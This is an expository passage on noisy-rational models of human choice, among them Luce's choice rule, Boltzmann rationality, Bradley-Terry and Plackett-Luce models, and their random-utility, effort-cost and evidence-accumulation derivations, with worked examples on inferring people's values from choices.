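# Noisy-rational models of human choice and what they reveal about people's values

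## What does Luce's choice rule say?

Noisy-rational models are mathematical descriptions of human choice in which a person tends to pick what they value more but sometimes, by chance, picks something else. The best known is Luce's choice rule, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. The rule gives every option a positive number, called its strength, and the chance that a person picks an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. Economists call the rule multinomial logit. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that it is called softmax in neuroscience and cognitive psychology. Developers of large language models use its two-option version when they train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

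In many of these uses, a learner (a researcher or a machine) applies the rule in reverse to infer people's values from their choices. What the learner can infer depends on whether those choices are random in the way the rule assumes.

It is easy to show that people's choices are random in some way. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had people choose between lotteries and asked some of the questions three times. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of participants changed their answer to a repeated question. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because 71% also switched when the three repetitions came in a row and the experimenters had told them so.

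How often people switch depends on how close the options are. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants faced a choice between lotteries again after the procedure had adjusted it until they were nearly indifferent, and they repeated their earlier answer 70.8% of the time. People also waver over more ordinary options, such as colours. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, participants saw pairs of colours four times each and picked the same colour all four times for about 7 pairs in 10. Coin-flipping would produce that agreement for 1 pair in 8. Such choices therefore show considerable consistency as well as considerable variation.

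A theory that predicts the probability of each choice from a menu (the set of options a person chooses from on one occasion) could be right about people who choose differently when they see the same menu again, whereas a theory that predicts a single choice for each menu will be wrong about them at least some of the time.

### From the axiom to the ratio

Luce didn't begin with strengths. He began with an axiom about how a person's probabilities on one menu relate to their probabilities on another. Take someone who can have tea, coffee or juice. Under the axiom, the chance that they pick tea equals the chance that their pick is one of the two hot drinks, times the chance that they pick tea when tea and coffee are the only drinks available. In general, for a large menu M and any smaller menu S inside it that still contains option A:

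P(A, M) = P(S, M) × P(A, S)

Here P(A, M) is the probability of picking A from M, and P(S, M) is the probability that the pick from M is in S.

In this formula, P(A, S) is the chance of A on a separate occasion, when the person sees only S. The rule therefore assumes that taking options off the menu changes a person's probabilities exactly as conditioning would. If P(A, S) instead meant the chance of A given that the pick from M fell in S, the formula would be the ordinary one for conditional probability and trivially true. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Luce's motivation was that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the field and then choosing from what remains. He granted that in complex decisions the result probably depends on how they narrow it, but argued that in simple decisions it should not, so the product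 on the right must be the same for every S.

Now suppose that no probability is zero, and take two options A and B that both belong to S. The axiom applies to each:

P(A, M) = P(S, M) × P(A, S)

P(B, M) = P(S, M) × P(B, S)

Divide the first line by the second and the common factor P(S, M) cancels:

P(A, M) / P(B, M) = P(A, S) / P(B, S)

The odds of choosing A over B are therefore the same on the large menu as on the small one. Since S could contain only A and B, the odds on every menu that includes both equal the odds when they are the only two options. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

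The ratio form takes one more step. Let T be the menu that holds every option under consideration, and let each option's strength s be its probability on T. Put T in the place of M in the axiom and rearrange, and P(A, S) comes out as P(A, T) divided by P(S, T). But P(S, T) is only the sum of the strengths of the options in S. So

P(A, S) = s(A) / (sum of the strengths of all options in S)

which is Luce's choice rule. Multiplying every strength by the same positive constant changes nothing, because the constant appears above and below the line. Strengths of 3 and 1 describe the same person as strengths of 300 and 100. The argument also runs in reverse, since s(A) over M's total equals S's total over M's total, times s(A) over S's total, and that is the axiom again.

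In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove these equivalences in full. They also show that zero probabilities need to be ruled out only for pairs. Suppose each option has a positive chance of being picked from any pair that includes it, but A has no chance of being picked from some larger menu M. Take any other option B on M and apply the axiom with S as the pair of A and B. The left side, P(A, M), is zero. On the right, A's chance against B alone is positive, so the chance that the pick from M is A or B must be zero, which means B has no chance on M either. The same argument applies to every other option on M, so the person picks nothing from M, which contradicts the setup.

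That paper takes its title from Luce, who in 1977 called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality" and a natural probabilistic version of a principle that the economist Kenneth Arrow had used for choices without noise. Under Arrow's principle, someone who picks salmon from a long menu will pick it again if the menu is shortened but still includes salmon. Luce's axiom is an attractive standard of consistency but a strong claim about how people actually choose, and it notoriously runs into trouble when options are similar. This doesn't seem to have worried Luce. Batchelder (2012), in *Duncan Luce 1925-2012*, writes that Luce never offered the axiom as the correct theory of choice. He meant it as a simple theory with many consequences, so that when an experiment contradicted one, researchers could see which assumption needed work.

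### Values and the rationality parameter

A strength is a statement about frequencies. To connect it with what a person wants, a model attaches a value to each option, a number for how much the person wants it (economists call this number utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward). It then sets

strength = exp(β × value)

where exp is the exponential function and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or greater. Luce's rule with strengths of this kind is Boltzmann rationality. It is the same thing as the softmax and the multinomial logit. Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so the new form fits exactly the data that the old one fits. What it adds is an interpretation in which differences in value do the work:

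odds of A against B = exp(β × (value of A − value of B))

Raising every value by 5 leaves all the odds alone. Each extra unit of value multiplies an option's odds by exp(β).

At β = 0, every strength equals 1, so the person is equally likely to pick any option, whatever its value. As β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. If two options tie for best, the probability of each approaches 1/2. The table gives the rounded probabilities for a menu of three options with values 2, 1 and 0.

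| β | Value 2 | Value 1 | Value 0 | Odds of best against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.65 to 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.72 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 22,000 to 1 |

In the row for β = 1, the strengths are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Removing the worst option lowers the total to 10.11, so the remaining two get 73% and 27%. The odds between them stay at 2.72 to 1. The worst option's 9 percentage points are split in that same proportion, with about 6.6 going to the best option and 2.4 to the second. Luce's axiom also holds, since the chance of choosing one of the top two from the full menu was 91%, and multiplying that by 73% gives the best option's original share of about 67%.

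In this model, the person with β = 1 chooses the second-best option fairly often and the worst one seldom. How seldom depends on how much worse it is, so a learner can hope to infer more than an order of preference from noisy choices. But β and the values enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every value and halving β gives exactly the same behaviour, and a value of 2 has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale.

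### Pairs and rankings

With only two options on the menu, Luce's rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. At β = 1, a gap in value of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the axiom that produced the rule puts no restriction on data that consist only of pairs. The only parts of the menu {A, B} that contain A are A alone and the whole menu, and the axiom is trivially true for both. The pairs are linked by a different condition, stated by the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, which requires odds to multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2.72 to 1, and B beats C at 2.72 to 1, then A must beat C at 7.39 to 1, or 88% of the time.

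The rule is quite restrictive. Ten options make 45 pairs, and the model has to produce all 45 probabilities from nine free numbers. The clearest case it can't fit is rock–paper–scissors, an example from *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and no set of strengths reproduces that.

Real data often mix pairs with larger menus, and then neither condition may apply directly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm consider an experiment with the menu {A, B, C} and three pairs, which set A, B and C each against a fourth option, D. The axiom doesn't apply because the data include no smaller menu inside {A, B, C}, and the chain condition doesn't apply because the pairs don't form a closed loop. The data can still violate Luce's rule. If people pick A over D more often than they pick B over D, but pick B more often than A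 from {A, B, C}, then A would have to be both stronger and weaker than B. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that data fit the rule exactly when, for every loop of overlapping menus, multiplying the choice probabilities in each direction around the loop gives the same product.

The rule extends naturally to rankings if it is applied repeatedly. The person chooses first place from the whole menu, second place from what is left, and so on. This is called the Plackett–Luce model because Plackett also derived it, in 1975, according to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018). If three options have values 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the chance that a person ranks them from highest to lowest value is 67% × 73%, or about 49%. The chance of the exact reverse is 9% × 27%, or about 2.4%. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that repeated selection under any choice model that satisfies IIA yields a Plackett–Luce distribution.

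The formula for pairs is older than Luce's work. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone came close to it in 1927 with a theory in which each option makes a fluctuating impression and the person chooses the option with the stronger one. His fluctuations followed the bell curve, which gives a slightly different formula, though Hamilton and colleagues say the two usually fit data about equally well. If the fluctuations follow a certain other distribution, Thurstone's theory yields Luce's rule exactly, which is one reason to expect the rule. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the ratio for pairs while working on chess, and called his numbers *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Hamilton and colleagues date his paper to 1928, while most others give 1929. It had little effect, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952. In 1959 Luce extended it from pairs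 to menus of any size and showed that his axioms allow no other model, according to the short history in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017).

### Options that nobody picks

Boltzmann rationality gives every option on the menu, however bad, some chance of being chosen at any finite β, because an exponential is never zero. Observed choices rarely fit this pattern. Horan writes in *Extended Luce Rules* that records of consumer purchases and trade flows almost always include options that nobody chose.

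Some of these zeros occur only because the sample is small. The worst option in the example above has a 9% chance of being chosen each time, so there is about a 15% chance that it is never chosen in 20 choices. Other zeros look real, because few people would knowingly take the gamble with the smaller chance of the same prize. Luce mentioned cases like this.

Giving such options a strength of zero doesn't solve the problem. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) describes a woman, Alice, who mostly picks wine over beer but sometimes picks the beer. She likes beer more than soda but sometimes picks soda over beer. Offered wine or soda, she always picks wine. If soda has strength zero because she never picks it over wine, then she can never pick it over beer either, but she sometimes does. Alice also breaks the axiom itself, in the form given above. If all three drinks are on one menu,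 the axiom implies that she never picks soda, because she never picks it over wine. Since she sometimes picks soda over beer, the axiom then implies that she never picks beer from this menu either. But she sometimes picks beer over wine, so the axiom also requires that she sometimes pick beer from it.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues work out what follows from keeping the axiom in that form but allowing choice probabilities of zero. The person first finds the options that are best by some fixed ranking, and the ratio rule then only breaks ties among them. This model can't account for Alice's choices.

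Luce's 1959 book had an extra clause for this situation, which Horan thinks much of the later literature overlooked. If an option is never chosen over some other option on the menu, removing it doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. With that clause, Alice's choices are consistent, because soda drops out whenever wine is available. Echenique and Saito give a version with a threshold, in which an option drops out whenever a rival is more than a certain number of times as strong. Suppose the strengths are 6 for wine, 3 for beer and 1 for soda, and the threshold is a factor of five. Alice then chooses wine over beer 67% of the time, beer over soda 75% of the time, and wine over soda every time.

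Adding a threshold to Luce's rule, so that some options are never chosen, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when others are added. For example, a person might choose beer over soda 3 to 1 when those are the only options, but never choose soda once wine is available. It is also hard to tell from data whether anyone's choices require a threshold. Horan shows that a person who follows the original rule, and so has at least a small chance of choosing any option, will appear to have a threshold if the sample is too small to include their rare choices.

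## Why might people's choices follow the rule?

Luce's axiom describes how a person's choice probabilities on one menu relate to those on another, but it doesn't explain why they would relate that way. One explanation assumes that people's values fluctuate from moment to moment, another that deliberation takes effort, and a third that people gather evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. All three lead to the same formula, at least for two options, but the noise in it represents something different in each.

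### Values that fluctuate

Thurstone's theory, in which people choose the option that makes the strongest impression at the time, is a random utility model. Each option has a fixed value, but its momentary value is drawn afresh at every choice,

momentary value = value + noise

and the highest draw wins. The person never picks something that seems worse to them at that moment, so all the randomness comes from the draws.

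Thurstone assumed that the noise followed a bell curve. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, points out that Thurstone had no reason specific to choice for this assumption. The bell curve was widely used in statistics and fit his data, and he suggested that others might try different shapes, such as a triangular one. Holman and Marley later found that noise with a double exponential, or Gumbel, distribution gives Luce's rule exactly. In this distribution, the probability that the noise falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side, so an option sometimes seems much better than usual but seldom seems much worse.

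The proof is easiest to follow if we picture the choice as a race. Each option has an alarm that rings at a random time, and the person takes the option whose alarm rings first. At every instant, each alarm that hasn't rung has a chance of ringing proportional to its option's strength, however much time has passed. The probability that a given option's alarm rings first is therefore that option's strength divided by the summed strengths of all the options, which is Luce's rule.

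To turn the race into a random utility model, take minus the logarithm of each waiting time, so that the shortest wait becomes the highest score. Each waiting time is a random time Y, drawn separately for each option from the same distribution, divided by the option's strength. Its score is therefore

−log(Y / strength) = log(strength) − log(Y) = β × value + noise

because strength = exp(β × value). The noise here is −log(Y), and it has the Gumbel distribution.

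Dividing the score by β doesn't change which option scores highest, and it leaves value + noise/β. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so in units of value the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. For the person in the earlier example, with values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, this is a bit larger than the gap between neighbouring options, which is why they pick the best one only 67% of the time.

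The model allows several explanations of the fluctuations. They could be real changes in taste, as when someone wants soup more on a cold day. *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a person who tries to maximise value but makes mistakes in evaluating the options, perhaps for lack of information. Economists also use the noise term for anything that matters to the person but is missing from the researcher's data, such as a commuter's heavy suitcase, in which case the person's choice may not be random at all.

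### Why Gumbel noise?

Choices between two options can't reveal the shape of the noise, even with unlimited data, because they depend only on the difference between two draws. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that a Thurstone model with independent noise gives Luce's formula for pairs exactly when those differences follow the logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has logistic differences, and so does Gumbel noise flipped so that its long tail points downwards, because flipping the noise doesn't change the distribution of differences. Yellott gives a third example, adapted from a 1964 paper by R. G. Laha, that also matches Luce's rule on every pair, though he remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

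The bell curve is an exception. If choices between pairs fit Thurstone's bell-curve version perfectly, the noise must follow a bell curve. Thurstone seems to have taken this for granted in 1927, though the theorem behind it was not proved until 1936.

With three options, the different kinds of noise lead to different choice probabilities. The table uses values of 2, 1 and 0 again, with β = 1.

| | Value 2 | Value 1 | Value 0 |
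|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Gumbel noise upside down | 70% | 24% | 5% |

Gumbel noise and its upside-down version give the same probabilities on any pair from this menu. But with the upside-down version, the odds of choosing the second-best option over the worst rise from 2.7 to 1 when those two are alone to 4.6 to 1 on the full menu, which violates IIA. Yellott proves that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule for three options and all the pairs among them.

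The theorem requires the noise to be independent across options. If a good mood adds the same random amount to every option's momentary value, it changes no choices, so no experiment of this kind could detect it. Once the noise can be correlated across options, choices no longer determine its distribution.

To explain why people would follow Luce's rule, we now need to explain why their values would fluctuate in this particular way. Yellott answers by comparing a menu of a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk with a menu of a hundred identical copies of each, from which the person still takes only one drink. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same for both menus. Yellott proves that, among Thurstone models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies.

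This is because the person now compares the best cup of each drink. The highest of a hundred Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by log(100). The shift is the same for coffee, tea and milk, so it doesn't affect the choice. The highest of a hundred draws from a bell curve varies much less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 instead of 1. With bell-curve noise, someone whose value for coffee exceeds their value for tea by one standard deviation of the noise would choose coffee over tea 76% of the time with one cup of each, and about 95% of the time with a hundred of each. If the noise had an upper limit, then with enough cups every drink would get a draw close to that limit, and the person would almost always choose their favourite.

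This argument assumes that a hundred indistinguishable cups each get a separate random draw. If the person's appetite for coffee fluctuates instead, the values of all the coffee cups should rise and fall together. Extra cups would then make no difference, whatever the distribution of the noise, and the argument would give no reason to prefer Gumbel. The premise also requires every option on the menu to be multiplied equally. If only the coffee is multiplied, Luce's rule implies that people choose coffee more often as cups are added, which is much harder to defend.

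The noise could also be roughly Gumbel if people judge each option by the most attractive of many considerations that come to mind. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws tends towards a Gumbel distribution, just as the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a bell curve. But someone would have to show that people do judge options this way.

The shape of the noise matters when people choose the worst option. Suppose the person gets the same kind of draws as before and rejects the option with the lowest one. A natural version of Luce's rule for rejections inverts the strengths, so that weaker options are rejected more often. Luce proved in 1959 that no Thurstone model can satisfy the rule for both favourites and rejections, if preferring A to B is as likely as rejecting B from the pair, unless every option is equally likely. Yellott explains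 that picking the lowest draw is the same as reversing all the draws and picking the highest, and reversed Gumbel noise has a different shape from the original. In the example, the person would reject the worst option 70% of the time, while Luce's rule with inverted strengths gives 67%.

Yellott solves this by assuming that people reverse the values but not the noise when naming the option they want least. The mathematics then works, but the assumption fits poorly with the idea that the noise comes from changes in taste. Someone who wants soup more than usual today should be less likely than usual to name it as the thing they want least.

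### Saving effort

The person's values could also be fixed, with the randomness coming from how hard they try to find the best option. The mathematics of this idea uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is the sum of −p × log(p) over all the options, where p is each option's probability. It is zero when the person always picks the same option, and highest when every option is equally likely.

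Suppose the person's choice probabilities make the following quantity as large as possible:

expected value + entropy / β

Now shift a tiny amount of probability from option B to option A. Expected value changes at the rate (value of A − value of B), and entropy changes at the rate log p(B) − log p(A). At the maximum, no such shift can help, so the two effects must cancel:

value of A − value of B = (log p(A) − log p(B)) / β

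Multiplying by β and taking exponentials gives the odds of A against B as exp(β × (value of A − value of B)), which is Boltzmann rationality. At the maximum, every option has a probability above zero, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as an option's probability starts to increase from zero.

In the three-option example with β = 1, always picking the best option scores 2. Choosing at random scores 1 for expected value and 1.10 for entropy, or 2.10 altogether. Luce's probabilities score 1.58 and 0.83, for a total of 2.41, the highest possible.

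The algebra so far doesn't explain why entropy should count in a choice's favour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, answer with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Many sets of probabilities have the same average shortfall, and they take the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that any other would build in extra assumptions. The result is Boltzmann rationality, and the shortfall determines β. In the example, an average shortfall of 1 corresponds to β = 0, 0.42 to β = 1, and 0.05 to β = 3. Someone who does worse than random gets a negative β.

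Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent seems too strong. Simon's satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a satisficer might take the options worth 2 and 1 equally often and would never take the option worth 0, whereas the Boltzmann rule gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The exponential form comes from the decision to maximise entropy, which is sensible for an observer who knows only the average shortfall but isn't evidence about how people choose.

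In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) try to derive the entropy term from the effort of thinking. They model deliberation as a search in which a person samples possibilities at random until one is in a target set. If a tenth of the possibilities are in the target, the search takes ten samples on average. They require the effort to vary continuously with the fraction of possibilities in the target, to rise as that fraction shrinks, and to add up across stages, so that narrowing 100 possibilities to 10 and then to 1 takes the same total effort as going straight from 100 to 1. Only a logarithm has these properties, so the effort is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of samples.

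In this theory, a person starts with some default probabilities and deliberation changes them. The person gets the expected value of the choice minus the cost of moving away from the defaults. The best trade-off is

probability of A = default probability of A × exp(β × value of A), divided by the same product summed over the menu

If the defaults are equal, they cancel and Luce's rule remains, with β measuring how cheap deliberation is.

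Ortega and colleagues assume that a person choosing between options never thinks about the effort involved. The person tries to find the best option until something interrupts them, and to an outside observer the result looks like a trade-off. This assumption avoids a regress in which working out the best trade-off would itself take effort, and working out how much effort to spend on that would take more.

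They also describe a procedure that produces these probabilities. The person draws an option at random from the defaults and accepts it with probability exp(β × (its value − the best value available)). If they reject it, they draw again. If three options have values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person accepts them 100%, 37% and 14% of the time when they come up. The person draws twice on average and chooses the best option 67% of the time. With β = 3, they draw 2.9 times on average and choose the best option 95% of the time. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that search effort rose roughly in proportion to β, while the gains in value diminished.

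A person could at least carry out this process without comparing everything on the menu. But they would need to know the best value available before finding it, and to accept options with exactly the right exponential probability. The logarithmic penalty for searching is also questionable. If every look takes the same time, a search ten times as long should carry ten times the penalty, but under the logarithm each tenfold increase adds the same amount.

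### Paying for information

Matejka and McKay's theory of rational inattention, published in 2015, assumes that people don't know the values of the options at first and that learning them takes effort. Before choosing, a person decides how closely to look. In *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) write the person's objective as expected value minus a penalty proportional to mutual information, which measures how much the person's choice probabilities vary with the true values. Mutual information is zero for a diner who orders the same dish whatever the kitchen is doing well that night, and high for one who always finds the best dish.

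The optimal probabilities have the same form as in the theory of deliberation costs, with β equal to one divided by the price of information. The default probabilities, which were a free assumption in that theory, are now how often the person picks each option on average across all the situations they might face. When the options look alike beforehand, these averages are equal, so they cancel, leaving the plain Luce rule, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note.

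When the options don't look alike beforehand, the prior weights stay in the formula. Suppose a diner choosing between fish and pasta knows that the fish is usually better and orders it on 80% of visits. Tonight the two are equally good, so the exponential terms are equal and only the prior weights matter. The diner still chooses fish with odds of 4 to 1. A learner who assumed plain Luce would mistake the diner's expectation for tonight's value and conclude that the fish was better by log(4)/β, or 1.39 if β = 1.

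The weights also depend on the menu, because adding a dish changes which information is worth gathering. Within one menu, each option still has a strength equal to its weight times exp(β × value), but that strength may differ on another menu. So rational inattention can violate IIA.

Polson and Zantedeschi write that in most applications, researchers simply assume this measure of information cost. Polson and Zantedeschi instead derive it from requirements on how to score forecasts. The most important requirement is that a forecast should get the same total score whether it is judged all at once or in stages. This is a good reason to use the measure when evaluating forecasts, but it doesn't show that the effort of human attention increases in the same way.

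### Consistency as a reason

Another argument treats the rule as a standard of coherence, as Luce did with his "canon of probabilistic rationality", without making any claim about what happens in people's heads. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a two-step account of the axiom, in which strengths only break ties among the best options. In this account, the options that a person might pick satisfy the same consistency condition as rational choices without noise.

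This supports Luce's phrase, but it does little to help anyone infer values from choices. Boltzmann rationality gives every option on the menu some chance of being chosen, so in this account all the options are tied for best. The 67%, 24% and 9% only describe how the tie is broken. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the tie-breaking strengths could reflect past experiences and mental associations that have no bearing on the merits of the options. A person's tie-breaking strengths could therefore be consistent and still reveal nothing about which options they value more.

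Seeing the person choose under different amounts of noise helps connect strengths with values. *Axiomatic Tests* gives conditions for making this connection. At each level of noise, every option must have some chance of being chosen, and Luce's axiom must hold. Probabilities must change smoothly with the noise. Whichever option is ahead at any level must still be ahead when the noise disappears, and ties must then split evenly. The last condition links the odds at different levels. For example, the odds at β = 3 may differ from the product of the odds at β = 1 and β = 2, but for each pair of options there must be some limit on such differences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the differences must then be zero, so the odds are exactly exp(β × difference in value), with the same values at every β.

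The result extends to cases where the experimenter can change the noise but doesn't know its scale, which suggests a practical test. Suppose time pressure makes people noisier. If it halves the logarithm of the odds for one pair of options but not for another, the person's choices don't come from fixed values with a single β that rises and falls.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) extends the consistency argument to decisions made in sequence. Someone choosing today has to judge what tomorrow's menu will be worth to them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. If a noisy person's own choice counts as a lottery, the menu in the example is worth 1.58. This valuation excludes an entropy term and means that adding an option can make a menu worse, since the best option alone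 is worth 2.

Pitis separates chance from choice. The usual axioms of expected utility apply to chance events in the world, such as the weather. Where the person chooses, he requires that:

- the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values;
- better options are more likely, and improving an option never makes the menu worth less;
- the probability of picking an option depends only on how much the menu would lose if that option were removed.

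With at least three options, these conditions yield Boltzmann rationality. They also fix the worth of a menu at log(sum of the strengths)/β, which equals expected value plus entropy/β. The menu in the example is worth 2.41. Removing the best option, which the person picks 67% of the time, would lower its worth by 1.09, and removing the worst, which they pick 9% of the time, would lower it by 0.09. The value of an action today is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the menu it is expected to lead to.

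Pitis reads the entropy term as the value of being able to choose for oneself. He acknowledges that his axioms assume this value rather than explain it, and that the condition about removing options is strong and his argument depends heavily on it. He also offers the axioms as a guide to designing artificial agents, whereas Luce was modelling people. He leaves open whether applying IIA at every step implies IIA between trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which matters for learners that treat a whole trajectory as one option.

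Several independent lines of argument lead to the same formula, which Pitis takes as evidence of its importance. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each derivation includes an assumption that already produces the exponential. In random utility the assumption is Gumbel noise, in the theories of effort it is a logarithmic cost, and none of these assumptions comes from observing people.

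### Two options, and a walk between thresholds

IIA, like Luce's axiom, doesn't restrict choices between two options, and Pitis notes that any curve that rises with the difference in value is compatible with IIA. Using the logistic curve for choices between pairs, as developers do when they train language models on human comparisons, therefore requires an extra assumption.

The assumption adds the condition that odds multiply along a chain of pairs. Under it, a person who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. Thurstone's bell-curve noise implies 89%, and a third model, published by Dawkins in 1969 and discussed by Yellott, implies 85%. In Dawkins's model, each option has a threshold, which is lower for options the person likes more, and a level of excitation varies at random. If the excitation clears only one option's threshold, the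 person picks that option. If it clears both, they pick at random, and if it clears neither, they wait for another draw.

Dawkins's model has no fluctuating values, but Yellott shows that when people choose between two options, it makes exactly the same predictions as a Thurstone model with exponentially distributed noise. So even with perfect data on pairs, we couldn't tell which of the two processes had produced the choices. With three options, no Thurstone model can match the predictions of Dawkins's model.

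One process, however, does lead to the logistic curve specifically. Suppose a person comparing A and B keeps a running tally of evidence, starting from zero. Each new piece of evidence moves the tally one step towards A with probability p, or one step towards B with probability 1 − p. The person picks whichever option first leads by k steps.

Take any sequence of evidence that ends in a choice of A. It contains exactly k more steps towards A than towards B. Now reverse every step, and the result is a sequence that ends in a choice of B. The first sequence is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p / (1 − p)) to the power k, and this factor is the same for every such pair of sequences. So the overall odds are

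odds of A against B = (p / (1 − p))^k

If the logarithm of p / (1 − p) is proportional to the difference in value, with a constant c, then the odds are exp(k × c × difference in value). This is the logistic curve with β = k × c.

Psychologists usually work with a continuous version called the drift-diffusion model, in which the steps are tiny and very frequent. The tally drifts towards the better option at an average speed proportional to the difference in value, with random fluctuations along the way. The odds of choosing the better option are then exp(2 × drift × threshold / variance of the fluctuations), so the probability of choosing it is again a logistic function of the difference in value. This result requires the drift to be proportional to the difference in value and the tally to start midway between the thresholds. If large differences in value hardly increased the drift further,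 the curve would flatten out early.

In this model the noise is in the evidence, and it affects the choice less when the person is more cautious. If each step favours A with probability 0.6 and the threshold is 3, the person picks A 77% of the time, after about 8 steps on average. Doubling the threshold to 6 raises that to 92%, but the person then takes about 25 steps on average. A learner who sees only the choices would find that β had doubled, and might conclude that the person cared twice as much about the difference, when they had only taken more time.

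The model also predicts that choices of the worse option take as long on average as choices of the better one, because a sequence of evidence and its mirror image have the same length. Testing this requires data on response times as well as choices. For menus of three or more, there is no single natural way to extend the model, and whether the result follows Luce's rule depends on the details of the extension. Evidence accumulation therefore supports the logistic curve for pairs, where IIA imposes no constraint, but it doesn't justify the rule on larger menus.

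### What is the menu worth to the person?

Most of these disagreements matter for helping a person but not for predicting their choices. The table shows what the three-option menu is worth to the person at β = 1 under three accounts of the noise. All three accounts give the options values of 2, 1 and 0, and predict that the person chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

| What the noise is | How to work out the menu's worth | Worth |
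|---|---|---|
| Changing taste | Average of the highest momentary value | 2.41 |
| Error | Average value of what the person picks | 1.58 |
| Saved effort | The same average, minus the cost of deliberating | 1.31 |

The first row assumes that the fluctuations average zero, and the last uses the information cost of Ortega and colleagues with equal defaults.

Suppose a machine has learned the values correctly and offers to give the person the best option, worth 2, every time. If the noise reflects changing tastes, the person should refuse. On the days when they would have picked the option with the lowest average value, it was what they wanted most, and they should be willing to give up as much as 0.41 to keep choosing for themselves. If the noise reflects error, they should accept, because their mistakes lose them 0.42 on average. If it comes from saving effort, they gain 0.69 by accepting,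 since they avoid both the mistakes and the deliberation.

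## How well does the rule fit choices between two options?

IIA doesn't constrain choices between only two options, so tests of Luce's rule on such choices have to look at people's errors, meaning choices of the lower-valued option. The rule implies that errors become rarer at a particular rate as the gap in value widens, and that nothing else about the pair affects the error rate. Researchers have tested these claims mainly with gambles, because they can adjust the prizes and probabilities in small steps and ask about the same pair more than once.

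### Curves that agree at one point

A person with β = 1 picks the better of two options 73% of the time when the gap between them is 1. Two other models can match that figure. One, which economists call the probit model, uses Thurstone's bell-curve noise instead of the logistic curve. The other uses a constant error rate, so the person always knows which option is better but picks the worse one 27% of the time, however large the gap. The table gives the chance of an error in each model.

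| Gap in value | Logistic | Probit | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 9,000 | 27% |

The logistic and probit columns are nearly the same for hard choices, the kind experimenters mostly ask about. Even at a gap of 3, someone would have to answer the same question about 700 times before the two predictions differed by two standard errors. So most experiments can distinguish either curve from a constant error rate, but not from the other curve.

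The difference between these models matters when someone gets an easy choice wrong. Suppose a learner knows that one of two options is better by 6, but not which one, and sees the person pick B. This multiplies the odds that B is better by about 400 under the logistic curve, about 9,000 under the probit, and only 2.7 under a constant error rate. If people also press the wrong button once in every hundred choices, nearly all errors at a gap of 6 would be slips, and a learner who assumed probit noise would treat each one as overwhelming evidence about what the person values.

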